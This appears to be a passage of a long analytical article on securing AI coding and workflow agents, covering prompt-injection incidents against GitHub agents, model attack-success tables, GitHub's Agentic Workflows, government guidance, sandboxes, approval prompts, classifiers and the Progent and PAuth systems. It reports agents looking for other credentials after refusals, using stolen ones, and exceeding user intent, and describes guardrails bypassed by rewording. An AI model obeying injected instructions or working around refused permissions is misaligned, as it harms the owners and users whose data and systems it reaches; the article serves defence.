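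The agent had a shell, web access and permission to write files on the runner, but according to Khan it needed only to read files and use a few GitHub commands. Cline concluded that giving a model a shell in this position is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It promised that future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell. It also stopped using caches in its release workflows and moved npm publishing to OIDC.

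The workflow token already had narrow permissions, so narrowing it further could not have prevented this attack. An agent's permissions include everything it can reach from the machine it runs on, and at Cline that included a cache that a more powerful workflow relied on.

### The reviewer that refused

On 28 February 2026, hackerbot-claw tried to misdirect a Claude-based code reviewer at the ambient-code/platform project. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes two pull requests that changed CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude reads before starting work. The workflow downloaded the attacker's version and directed Claude to follow it. In the first pull request, the new instructions were to change the project's README file, commit the change, and post a comment approving the pull request. The second disguised similar instructions as ordinary review policy.

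Claude recognised both attempts, refused to follow the instructions and posted warnings to the maintainers.

The workflow's token allowed changes to the project's code, although a reviewer only needs to read code and post comments. Anthropic's examples give read-only access to the code. But the project had limited Claude to a few commands for viewing pull requests, commenting on them and listing issues. Sharma credits this list as another layer of protection, and it would probably have stopped the commit even if Claude had been fooled. The false approval was only a comment, which the list allowed, so the project depended on the model's judgement to prevent it.

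Isbarov and colleagues tested how reliable that judgement is. They built temporary repositories on GitHub, ran real workflows in them, and tried each attack five times. Some attacks put the instructions in a pull request or issue, and others put them in a file such as CLAUDE.md. Here are the results for six of the nine models:

| Model | Successful attacks through a pull request or issue | Successful attacks through an instruction file |
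|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Attacks through instruction files worked better because the software around the model presents those files as the owner's instructions, even when a stranger supplied them. A project can fix that without improving the model. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are encouraging, but five failed attempts in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 43%. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, someone who opens 20 pull requests has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

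One of the attacks needed no credentials. A pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in a comparison, along with an instruction file with the claim that a separate team reviewed such code. Claude approved the comparison, although it had reported the flaw when the file was absent.

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several defences against nine attacks that had all succeeded without any defence. The simplest was a one-line setting that stops the checkout action from leaving the job's token in a file on the runner. It blocked three of the attacks, and the reviewer still completed all five of its legitimate test tasks. When they combined this setting with fewer tools and removed instruction files from the download, only two attacks succeeded, but the reviewer failed one legitimate task. Refusing to run for outsiders blocked all nine attacks, but a project that does this loses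 automatic help with outsiders' contributions, which are the ones it knows least about.

### Giving the writing to another job

GitHub (2026) released its own answer, Agentic Workflows, as a public preview on 11 June. A maintainer describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool converts the description into an Actions workflow with fixed limits. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed the agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. The workflow therefore has to be safe even when the model is fooled.

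The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner that holds no secrets. When the agent contacts the AI company's service, a program outside the container adds the key. Another program holds the GitHub credential and lets the agent read but not write. A firewall restricts which websites the agent can contact.

To change something, an agent records a request. After the agent has stopped, a separate job checks the request against a list of permitted actions, removes secrets and unwanted content, and carries out whatever remains. Granite, the research system that Moazen and colleagues built, also kept the real token away from the code that used it.

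Suppose a small library wants an agent to label new issues. Using the options in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the relevant settings could be:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read

safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, documentation]
    max: 1
    max-labels: 2
```

A user reports a crash. The agent reads the issue, looks at the code and requests the label "bug". The writing job checks that "bug" is on the list and that the agent has made only one request with no more than two labels, then adds the label. By default, the job can label only the issue that started the workflow.

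Suppose the issue contains hidden instructions to push a change to the code, and the agent follows them. The code doesn't change, because the agent's access is read-only and the writing job has no action for pushing code. If the instructions are to add a label called "release-approved", the writing job rejects it. Both safeguards work without the model detecting the attack or the maintainer foreseeing every harmful request.

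Splitting the work into two jobs isn't enough if the job that reads strangers' text still has too much access. OpenAI's Codex project already used one job to choose issue labels and another to apply them, but *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a route from the labelling agent to the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm.

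### Harm within the permitted outputs

The labelling agent can still apply the wrong permitted label. An attacker could get the agent to label their own bug report as a question, which would only be annoying. Mislabelling other people's reports would be worse, which is a good reason to keep the agent limited to one issue. An attacker could also open hundreds of issues to run up the project's AI bill, and limits on labels don't prevent that.

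Labels can leak information too, but very slowly. With three labels and at most two per issue, there are seven possible results, including no label. Each issue therefore conveys less than three bits, and leaking a password of 20 random lowercase letters would take at least 34 issues.

Some projects use labels to start other workflows. If a "release-approved" label were on the permitted list and started a release, a stranger might be able to publish software by persuading the agent to apply it. GitHub lets maintainers block labels by pattern, which helps projects with too many labels to list. But a maintainer who relies only on blocked patterns has to remember every dangerous label.

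Permission to comment is riskier, because a comment can contain almost anything the agent has read. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows that answered issues in a public repository and could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team at Noma Security posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by varying the wording.

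The agent never needed write access to the private repository, and it was allowed to post the comment. The owner had let the agent read private text and post publicly, and had let a stranger influence what it posted. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix. Owners of such workflows can still prevent this leak by letting the agent read only the public repository whose issues it answers.

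Code review is harder to contain, because the agent's opinion is the output. When Isbarov and colleagues let the reviewing agent give advice but not merge code, all four attacks on its judgement still produced a misleading review. A maintainer who reads the code independently may catch the flaw, but one who relies on the agent instead probably won't. GitHub offers an experimental output that merges pull requests automatically once they pass set checks. If a project counts the agent's approval as one of those checks, a stranger's wording could affect what enters its code, even though the agent has no write permission.

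## Which earlier rules fit agents, and where open-ended tasks break them

The owner of an issue-labelling agent can list everything it should do and block the rest, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that investigates outages or fixes whatever bug a developer describes. Governments and software companies published a good deal of advice on agent permissions in 2026. Most of it repeats rules that CI services and cloud providers had already learned from thefts and accidents, and much less of it covers open-ended tasks.

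On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA warned that agents could escalate their privileges and make it hard to tell who was accountable. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), this was the five countries' first guidance specifically on AI agents.

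### What the guidance keeps

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published more detailed advice in March, and Microsoft did so in July. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security standards many companies follow, is also working on the subject. They largely agree on the basics.

Each agent should have its own identity, because a shared account hides who did what. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran but not who authorised it. When an agent works for a person, CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends a token that names both, so that each system can check the permissions of both. Hardy's compiler had no comparable way to indicate when it was using the customer's authority. The token doesn't solve prompt injection, though. If a stranger's text misleads an agent working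 for Alice, the agent's request still carries a token that names her.

Credentials should expire quickly. CoSAI wants the tokens that pass authority from a person to an agent to last seconds or minutes. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two NIST staff members, also recommends tying each token to a secret key, which Heroku wanted to explore after the theft it suffered in 2022.

An agent should have only the tools and permissions its task requires. Microsoft suggests roles as narrow as "Create a draft ticket", separate roles for reading and for making changes, and a fixed list of approved tools. Owners should also log what those tools did. Microsoft considers a log of only the model's replies useless for investigating an incident. Similarly, in the PocketOS case, the agent's explanation of its own behaviour was the least reliable evidence.

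Permission checks have to happen outside the model. CoSAI and Microsoft both want every tool and data system to check each request itself instead of trusting the program that passed it on. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation in 1975.

### Where the advice differs

CoSAI and Microsoft disagree about how long an agent's identity should last. CoSAI wants each running copy to have an identity derived from its code, settings and policy. Microsoft would normally keep one identity for the agent's whole life and make any extra access temporary. CoSAI's approach makes it easier to shut down one misbehaving copy, while Microsoft's leaves administrators with fewer identities to review. A company could do both, and CoSAI seems to want that in places.

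CoSAI also requires proof that a high-risk agent is running the approved code and model before the agent can do anything serious. This check would detect that an attacker had replaced the model, but not that the approved model was following a stranger's instructions. CoSAI also isn't entirely consistent about shared accounts. It tells companies to eliminate them but allows a group of cooperating agents to use one service account, which makes it harder to tell which agent did something.

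NIST has mostly asked questions so far. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the responses and still invites comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

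NIST also plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026 its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. (An executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) Companies therefore have no official answer yet to the question about unpredictable actions.

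### Existing tools or a new permission model

Many companies already have "privileged access management" software, which gives administrators powerful access for one session, records what they do and then removes the access. In *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), Okta argues that this software suits agents too, and that only the identity record has to change, so that it names both the person and the agent.

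Okta supports this with a demonstration in which a security analyst logged in and asked an agent to investigate a production server. The agent had no credentials of its own for the server. Okta's software issued a certificate for that session, created a temporary account on the server and deleted the account afterwards. The agent was ready to work on the server 37 seconds after the analyst started.

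In testing, the model refused to read the file where Linux keeps scrambled passwords, but after a few attempts it agreed to examine a map of a program's memory, which sounded like a normal part of an investigation. The server blocked the command because an administrator had not included it among the commands allowed for that account.

This is good evidence for enforcement outside the model, though it covers one kind of task and comes from a company that sells the software. Okta, which sells both login systems and privileged-access software, also argues that customers should get the two from the same supplier.

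CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent* (2026) similarly tells companies to extend their existing systems instead of replacing them. Contributors to CoSAI's framework include employees of IBM, Google, Amazon, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and several of these companies sell such systems. Staff at NIST, which doesn't sell them, reached much the same conclusion, partly from public comments and conversations with the industry.

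Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that access systems designed for people and fixed applications "can't keep up", and proposes a framework built for agents. Silverlock, writing for the network company Cloudflare, makes a similar case in *The Agent Access Model*. Service accounts often have credentials that outlast an agent's task. Monitoring designed for human speed may react too late, and when agents call other agents, the record of who asked for the work can be lost. Silverlock would judge every action against the agent's task and what the agent has already read. Cloudflare sells a programmable network platform that would suit these controls.

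*Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper from Google's security staff, also moves permission decisions from whole applications to individual actions, and combines fixed rules with judgements by an AI system. Google developed the design within its parent company, Alphabet. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Google promises to publish performance data in later papers, so for now outsiders can judge only the idea.

The two sides are closer than they sound, since Okta, CoSAI and Cloudflare all rely on the same OAuth token-exchange standard, under which a token can name both the person and the agent. They disagree more about how closely permissions should follow the task. Okta's administrator wrote one set of rules for every investigation the agent might do. Silverlock would set a separate limit for each kind of task and tighten it as the task proceeds. This extra machinery is substantial, and worth building only if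 agents differ from the programs that companies already manage.

### The argument from open-ended tasks

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. An Android developer knows what an app does, selects the permissions it needs and presents them to the user at installation. Anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. With an agent, according to the paper, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language that can change over time.

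In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for hosting code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have written a rule allowing just those actions before the user typed the request.

If an agent has one fixed set of permissions for all its tasks, the set must include every permission that any of those tasks needs. Suppose there are ten tasks and each needs 4 permissions. The smallest sufficient set would contain 4 permissions if all the tasks need the same ones, and 40 if no two tasks share any. If the tasks overlap somewhat, the total might be 25.

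If an agent has 25 permissions to cover ten tasks and each run uses 4, every run leaves 21 spare. An attacker who misleads the agent during any task can try to use all 25. If the owner adds an eleventh task that needs two new permissions, each run of the other ten leaves 23 spare, even though those tasks haven't changed.

The calculation treats all permissions as equal, although twenty spare permissions to read public files matter less than one to delete a database. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a more realistic case. A coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older kind of personal access token that has full access to repositories. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

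A token that can only read one repository is much safer than one with broad access. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Rather than keep replacing the token, most people will probably create one that covers everything.

Any program that does several jobs with one credential has permissions that some of those jobs don't need, so this problem isn't unique to agents. GitHub workflows had it, and GitHub addressed it by letting developers write a separate permission list for each job. The argument that agents are different therefore depends on a further claim, that nobody can write such lists for an agent's tasks in advance.

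Permissions for open-ended tasks are hard to set in advance, partly because people invent new tasks after the agent is running. Even a familiar task can need different permissions depending on what the agent finds. An agent that investigates a failing build might find a typo in one file, a faulty component in another repository or an expired key. Each requires different access, and the agent learns which only after it has started.

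### Build jobs also run unknown code

A CI runner executes whatever is in a pull request or a dependency, including an attacker's code, as the changed-files attack showed. Engineers therefore could not always know what their programs would do, so such knowledge can't explain why CI worked.

But the engineers did know what each job was for. To test a contribution, a job has to read the code and report a result, whatever the contribution contains. If the contributor's code tries to change the main branch, GitHub can block the change without anyone studying the code, because no legitimate test of that project needs to change that branch. Owners sometimes missed a permission that a rarely used step required, but they could correct the list of permissions once and use it for years.

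An open-ended agent's legitimate needs vary, and so does the code it runs. A rule that refuses everything the owner didn't foresee will also refuse some work the user wants.

Earlier remedies designed for hostile code generally transfer well to agents, because they don't depend on predicting what the code will do. GitHub's Agentic Workflows keeps secrets away from the agent and makes changes in a separate job, and both protections work whatever the agent tries. Remedies that depend on predicting what access will be needed for legitimate work, such as a fixed permission list or a role trimmed to match usage logs, generally transfer well only when the agent keeps doing the same work.

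### Somebody still chooses the tools

For most agents inside companies, somebody connects the agent to particular systems and decides which tools it can use, so the claim that an agent has no developer is too strong. Okta's administrator didn't know which commands the model would choose, but could still decide what a security analyst's agent should be able to read. The administrator wrote rules for a job rather than for a particular program, as companies have long done for their staff.

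The claim is more accurate for general assistants, particularly those that work through a web browser. A short list of tools hardly limits a browser agent, because its main tools are clicking and typing, and the same click can open a page or delete a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system that checks the requests the browser sends to a website, which show more clearly than clicks and keystrokes do what an action will do. The system relies on information from each site's developers, so it will be slow to cover many sites.

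Software could also work out the permissions from the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out a difficulty that build jobs never had. Suppose the user who asked for a comment on issue 745 now wants a summary of it. The agent needs different permissions, but it may already have read text on the page that a stranger wrote. If the software considers everything the agent has seen when it sets the new permissions, the stranger can influence them. Clearing the agent's memory first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned about the issue.

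### Employees have open-ended jobs too

Employees may be a better comparison. Nobody can list everything an accountant or a system administrator will need to do this year. Companies give them roles that cover their usual work, grant extra access for unusual jobs and take it back afterwards. Microsoft recommends almost the same arrangement for agents, with a small permanent role and temporary additions.

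Suppose the owner of the agent with ten tasks divides them into two roles of five tasks each. One role needs 14 permissions and the other 15, with 4 in common, so together they still cover all 25. The agent uses only the role that fits its current task:

| Arrangement | Permissions available during a task | Spare permissions |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 25 | 21 |
| Two roles | 14 or 15 | 10 or 11 |
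| A separate set for each task | 4 | 0 |

Using two roles removes about half the surplus permissions, and the owner doesn't have to predict each task exactly. Many companies could do this now with their existing software.

Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem*, a practitioner's newsletter, observes that companies have largely failed to limit employees' access to when they need it, despite years of industry discussion. It suggests that agents may be easier to manage this way, since developers can build them to request and return credentials automatically. This seems plausible, because people ask for permanent access partly to avoid the tedium of repeated requests, which isn't a problem for agents.

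Researchers have also tried to make employees use access sparingly. Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 proposal for US intelligence agencies by JASON, a group of scientific advisers. Employees would spend tokens to access documents, and riskier access would require more of them. One token represented the risk of letting an average person with a "Secret" clearance view one document on screen for a day.

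In a later design, from 2012 and 2013, users paid for permissions from a budget that expired at the end of each period. Its designers worried that the constant decisions would burden users, and found it hard to price every task. They expected people to spend carefully, because anyone who used up the budget quickly was more likely to face an audit. An agent could compare prices at every step without tiring, but Parkinson and colleagues note that the threat of an audit would not deter it. Software outside the agent would have to enforce the budget.

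The comparison between employees and agents is weakest on surplus permissions. Companies have tolerated employees' surplus permissions because most people never use them. An accountant who could read the engineering files usually has no reason to, and would risk losing their job by copying them. An agent's owner can't rely on either restraint. Speed makes this worse, since an agent can copy a table to an outside server before anyone looks at an alert.

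Susceptibility to deception distinguishes agents from employees less clearly, because people often fall for fraudulent emails too. But a message that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive many others, while a fraudster has to fool employees more or less one at a time.

### Many agents do narrow, repeated work

The argument from open-ended tasks also doesn't apply to every agent. Silverlock's own example is an agent that runs every night for a finance team, collecting a report from a payment processor, comparing it with two ledgers and posting a short summary. Its needs are almost as predictable as those of a build job. The thousands of GitHub workflows that use an agent to sort issues or review code also often have the same trigger and instructions on every run. In the earlier arithmetic, this would mean that all ten tasks need nearly the same 4 permissions, so a fixed set would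 grant each task almost no permissions it doesn't need.

CoSAI therefore reserves its full set of controls for capable agents that handle money, personal data or production systems. For an agent that answers common questions from public information, it recommends only a narrow service account, short-lived credentials and basic logs. The owner of a narrow agent can apply the earlier rules now, without waiting for a new permission model.

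But narrow agents are sometimes given broader tasks later. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only has to find problems. When the team wants it to fix them too, somebody adds permission to make changes, usually more than the new work requires, and nobody reviews the role again. Tymshare's staff did much the same when they gave their compiler a licence to write statistics. Adding work to an agent is even easier, since it may take only a new sentence in the prompt. An owner can avoid this by assigning repairs to a second agent or role and leaving the first unable to change anything.

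### When a refused agent looks for another way

The comparison with build jobs fails more seriously when a system denies permission, because a build job usually stops with an error, while an agent may try something else. NIST staff warn in their August post that even an agent with tightly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or use a forgotten credential to get more access.

They give no figures for how often this happens, but the PocketOS agent looked for another credential, and the OpenAI model that entered Hugging Face's systems used stolen ones.

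Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default is weaker for agents, because it depends on somebody noticing a mistaken refusal. If an agent gets around the refusal and finishes the task, the owner may never learn that the agent lacked a permission or used one intended for something else. Owners should therefore look into refusals even when the agent reports success.

Forgotten credentials are also more dangerous with agents. An administrator can give an agent a narrow role and still leave an old administrator token in a file it can open. The agent may find and use that token while working on a task, whereas a build script will ignore the file unless somebody programmed it to look there. Before deploying an agent, the owner has to search every place it can reach for credentials, which is a much bigger job than writing its role.

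People, like agents, look for ways around restrictions. In 1973, Saltzer complained about users who had learned to work around a slow administrator. But an employee who borrows a colleague's password generally knows that this breaks a rule, and a manager can discipline them. An agent's owner has to block the workaround instead.

### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can cause some harm without working around its permissions. A reader commented under NIST's post that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". For example, CoSAI's sample policy lets an invoice agent pay an approved supplier up to 5,000 at a time if it is acting for an accounts analyst and the calculated risk is below a set level. If somebody misled the agent into making 100 such payments, it could send out 500,000 without exceeding the limit on any of them. CoSAI expects monitoring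 to catch a sudden rise in payments. A daily limit on total payments would be a simpler protection, but the sample policy doesn't include one.

Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk when somebody approves it, but the agent can combine information from all four and act on it in ways nobody approved.

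Risk grows faster than the number of permissions, because permissions can be harmful in combination. An agent with 4 permissions has 6 possible pairs and 4 possible groups of three, while an agent with 25 has 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but an administrator who reviews the 25 permissions one by one will miss the few that aren't.

Security researchers advise against giving an agent three abilities in the same session: reading text from strangers, reading private data, and sending information out or changing things elsewhere. The agent in the GitLost test had all three. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that would refuse whichever of the three the agent requested last.

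Companies have a similar rule for employees, called separation of duty, which stops one person from both requesting and approving a payment. Agents need a stricter version because an agent that reads a confidential file still has the contents in its memory after it gives up permission to read the file. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count everything the agent has been able to do since the session began, including abilities it no longer has. They haven't yet shown how well this works in practice.

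Dividing permissions among several agents doesn't necessarily help. CoSAI warns that two agents can pass information to each other and together do something that neither could do alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such combinations before deployment. The method counts two agents as connected if they can communicate directly or if one can write to something the other reads. It then treats each agent as potentially able to cause anything that the agents connected to it can do.

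In a large company this would connect nearly everything, so Parisel scores each link by how far apart the agents' resources are in the organisation:

```text
score = F × 2^-(2D + 1)
```

D is the number of organisational levels below the whole company that the resources share. F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. For two ordinary resources in different departments, D is 0 and the score is 1/2. If they are in the same department but different teams, D is 1 and the score is 1/8. The company chooses a threshold and examines the links whose scores reach it.

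The method would help find a support agent whose notes can influence a payment agent in another department. It could easily miss the shared cache at Cline, because both workflows were in one repository and the link between them would probably score low. Parisel leaves such links to ordinary least privilege, but at Cline a workflow token with narrow permissions didn't close the link.

These are still proposals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unsolved problems were limiting combined access and enforcing rules while an agent is running.

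Silverlock's design tries to do both with what Cloudflare calls a "Trust Ratchet", which can remove permissions during a task but never restore them. In the finance example, the agent loses its connections to the payment processor and vendor support before it receives the protected ledger data, but it can still post its summary to the finance team. A stranger's instruction hidden in the data therefore can't make the agent send the ledgers to either outside company.

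Silverlock concedes that a broad version of this rule will also block harmless work. If the ledgers don't match, a human accountant might contact the processor to ask why. The agent can't, because it has read the ledgers, so somebody has to authorise a new task and decide how much of what the agent found may go into it.

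## Approval prompts, sandboxes and permissions set for each task

An agent doing open-ended work may raise questions like the one about the finance agent's ledgers many times a day. Its owner can have it ask the user each time, confine it so that a bad decision does less harm, or use software that works out the right permissions from the task.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a request that is useful for comparing these approaches. The user says, roughly, "If the balance on my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The agent has to read one balance and make at most one payment. If the balance is $1,200, it should pay $300 to the Citi card, and any other amount or recipient is wrong.

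### Asking the user

The agent could ask before it pays. If it asks only for general permission to make transfers, the user has to allow every possible transfer or abandon the task. A prompt that shows the amount and recipient is much better, but the user can't tell whether $300 is right without looking up the balance, which is part of the work they wanted to avoid. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's user may have no security expertise, so they may be unable to answer more technical questions.

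Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

The 93% figure is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so a user who read every prompt carefully might also approve 93% of them. The figure doesn't show how many dangerous commands users saw, or how many of those they caught.

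Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, direct test of this with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

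Anthropic paid for this study and used it to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people working on their employer's live systems would presumably read more carefully. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, which would be expected from approval fatigue.

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of prompts about individual actions, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about a plan's quality rather than its safety, but the users had at least looked at the plan. People usually know what they want done, even when they don't know what a particular shell command does. An agent should therefore probably ask a few questions about its plan instead of many about its steps.

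Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### A second model in place of most prompts

Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and a later release made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

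Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project's folder, go ahead without review. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so persuasive or malicious text in them can't influence it directly. A fast check clears most actions, and a slower one re-examines the rest. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

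In one of Anthropic's examples of a blocked action, an agent ran into a login error and began searching files and environment variables for other tokens. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

Anthropic tried the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

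In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the 52 real cases are a better guide to how it handles ambiguous ones.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

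Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test automatic review against prompt injection. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access, and 5.83% succeeded when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the test shows much more about those models than about Anthropic's classifier.

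*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes an earlier stress test of one product's auto mode, which approved most of the actions that fell outside the scope of the request. Many actions that changed something never reached its classifier. A language model labelled the actions in the test, so some labels may be wrong.

### What a sandbox can and can't limit

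A sandbox limits what the programs run by an agent can do, whatever the agent decides. The operating system or a container controls which files the programs can open and which network addresses they can contact. If a coding agent can write only inside its project's folder, a command to delete the user's photos stored elsewhere fails, even if the user or a classifier has approved it.

A limit on file access works only if it covers every route to the file. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that some access checks applied only to individual tools. An agent refused by the file-editing tool could write to the same file through the shell. A limit in the operating system can cover both tools.

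Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs configuring, and that a task that needs the network or the rest of the user's computer breaks the isolation. Permissions also tend to stay open longer than necessary. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to edit a second source file during one step of its task. An ordinary sandbox may leave that file editable for the whole run. The paper's system, Portico, grants access when the step begins and withdraws it when the step ends.

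The bank request shows a more basic limit of sandboxes. A sandbox could keep the agent away from the user's files and block every address except those of Citi and Chase. But Chase can't see the sandbox, only a request with a valid token. If the token allows transfers, a payment of $5,000 to a stranger is as acceptable as one of $300 to the Citi card. The sandbox usually can't block one and allow the other, because the request is encrypted and only the address is visible from outside.

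PocketOS had the same problem. Blocking Railway's address would have saved PocketOS's database, but an agent that manages services on Railway needs that address. Permit.io, which sells access-control software, writes in *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* that a fully isolated agent with a broad GitHub token still has a lot of power.

Keeping the token outside the sandbox, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows does, stops the agent from copying it. The agent could still misuse it unless the program that attaches the token to the agent's requests also checks what each request does. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends checks that cover remote services as well as the local machine. It also recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't rewrite the build pipeline.

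### Checking each call against fixed rules

Progent, a research system, checks every tool call before it runs. Somebody first writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, meaning the details it supplies, such as an amount or a file name. For the bank request, the rules might look like this in simplified notation:

```text
allow  Citi.getBalance   if account is "my Citi card"
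allow  Chase.transfer    if recipient is "my Citi card" and amount <= 500
refuse everything else
```

The agent reads the balance, which the first rule allows, and then proposes a transfer of $300 to the Citi card. Progent finds the rule for transfers, checks the recipient and amount against it, and allows the call. If a malicious web page has caused the agent to propose paying John instead, the recipient doesn't match and Progent blocks the transfer. An ordinary program makes the comparison, so nothing the model writes can change the result.

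The same method works for code. *SWE-Misbehavior* (2026) set up Progent so that an agent asked to write one function could change only the file containing that function, and couldn't create or delete any others.

These rules are much narrower than a general permission to make transfers, but they still allow a payment of $499 when the right amount is $300. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because the correct amount depends on a balance that the person writing the rule doesn't know yet. Somebody also has to write rules for every kind of task. Progent can tighten a policy automatically during a task, but, according to Parkinson and colleagues, it needs approval to loosen one.

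### Deriving the permitted call from the request

Sharma and colleagues designed a system called PAuth to handle amounts like this one. It has each bank work out for itself which call the user's request implies:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent's software sends the signed text to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program. The model can't browse the web, so a malicious page can't influence the translation.
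3. Ordinary software extracts the part of that program that determines the call the bank should expect.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature and a record of where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase verifies the signature, calculates the right amount and compares it with the request.

In simplified form, Chase's expectation is:

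```text
balance = Citi.getBalance("my Citi card")
require balance > 1000
expect  Chase.transfer("my Chase account", "my Citi card", balance / 4)
```

If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay John, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The user sees a question only when the amount or payee doesn't match the permission set for the task.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 improper calls that changed amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. It accepted every legitimate task and stopped every improper call. Twenty-six of the tasks needed at least five tool calls, and without PAuth a careful user would have had to check each call.

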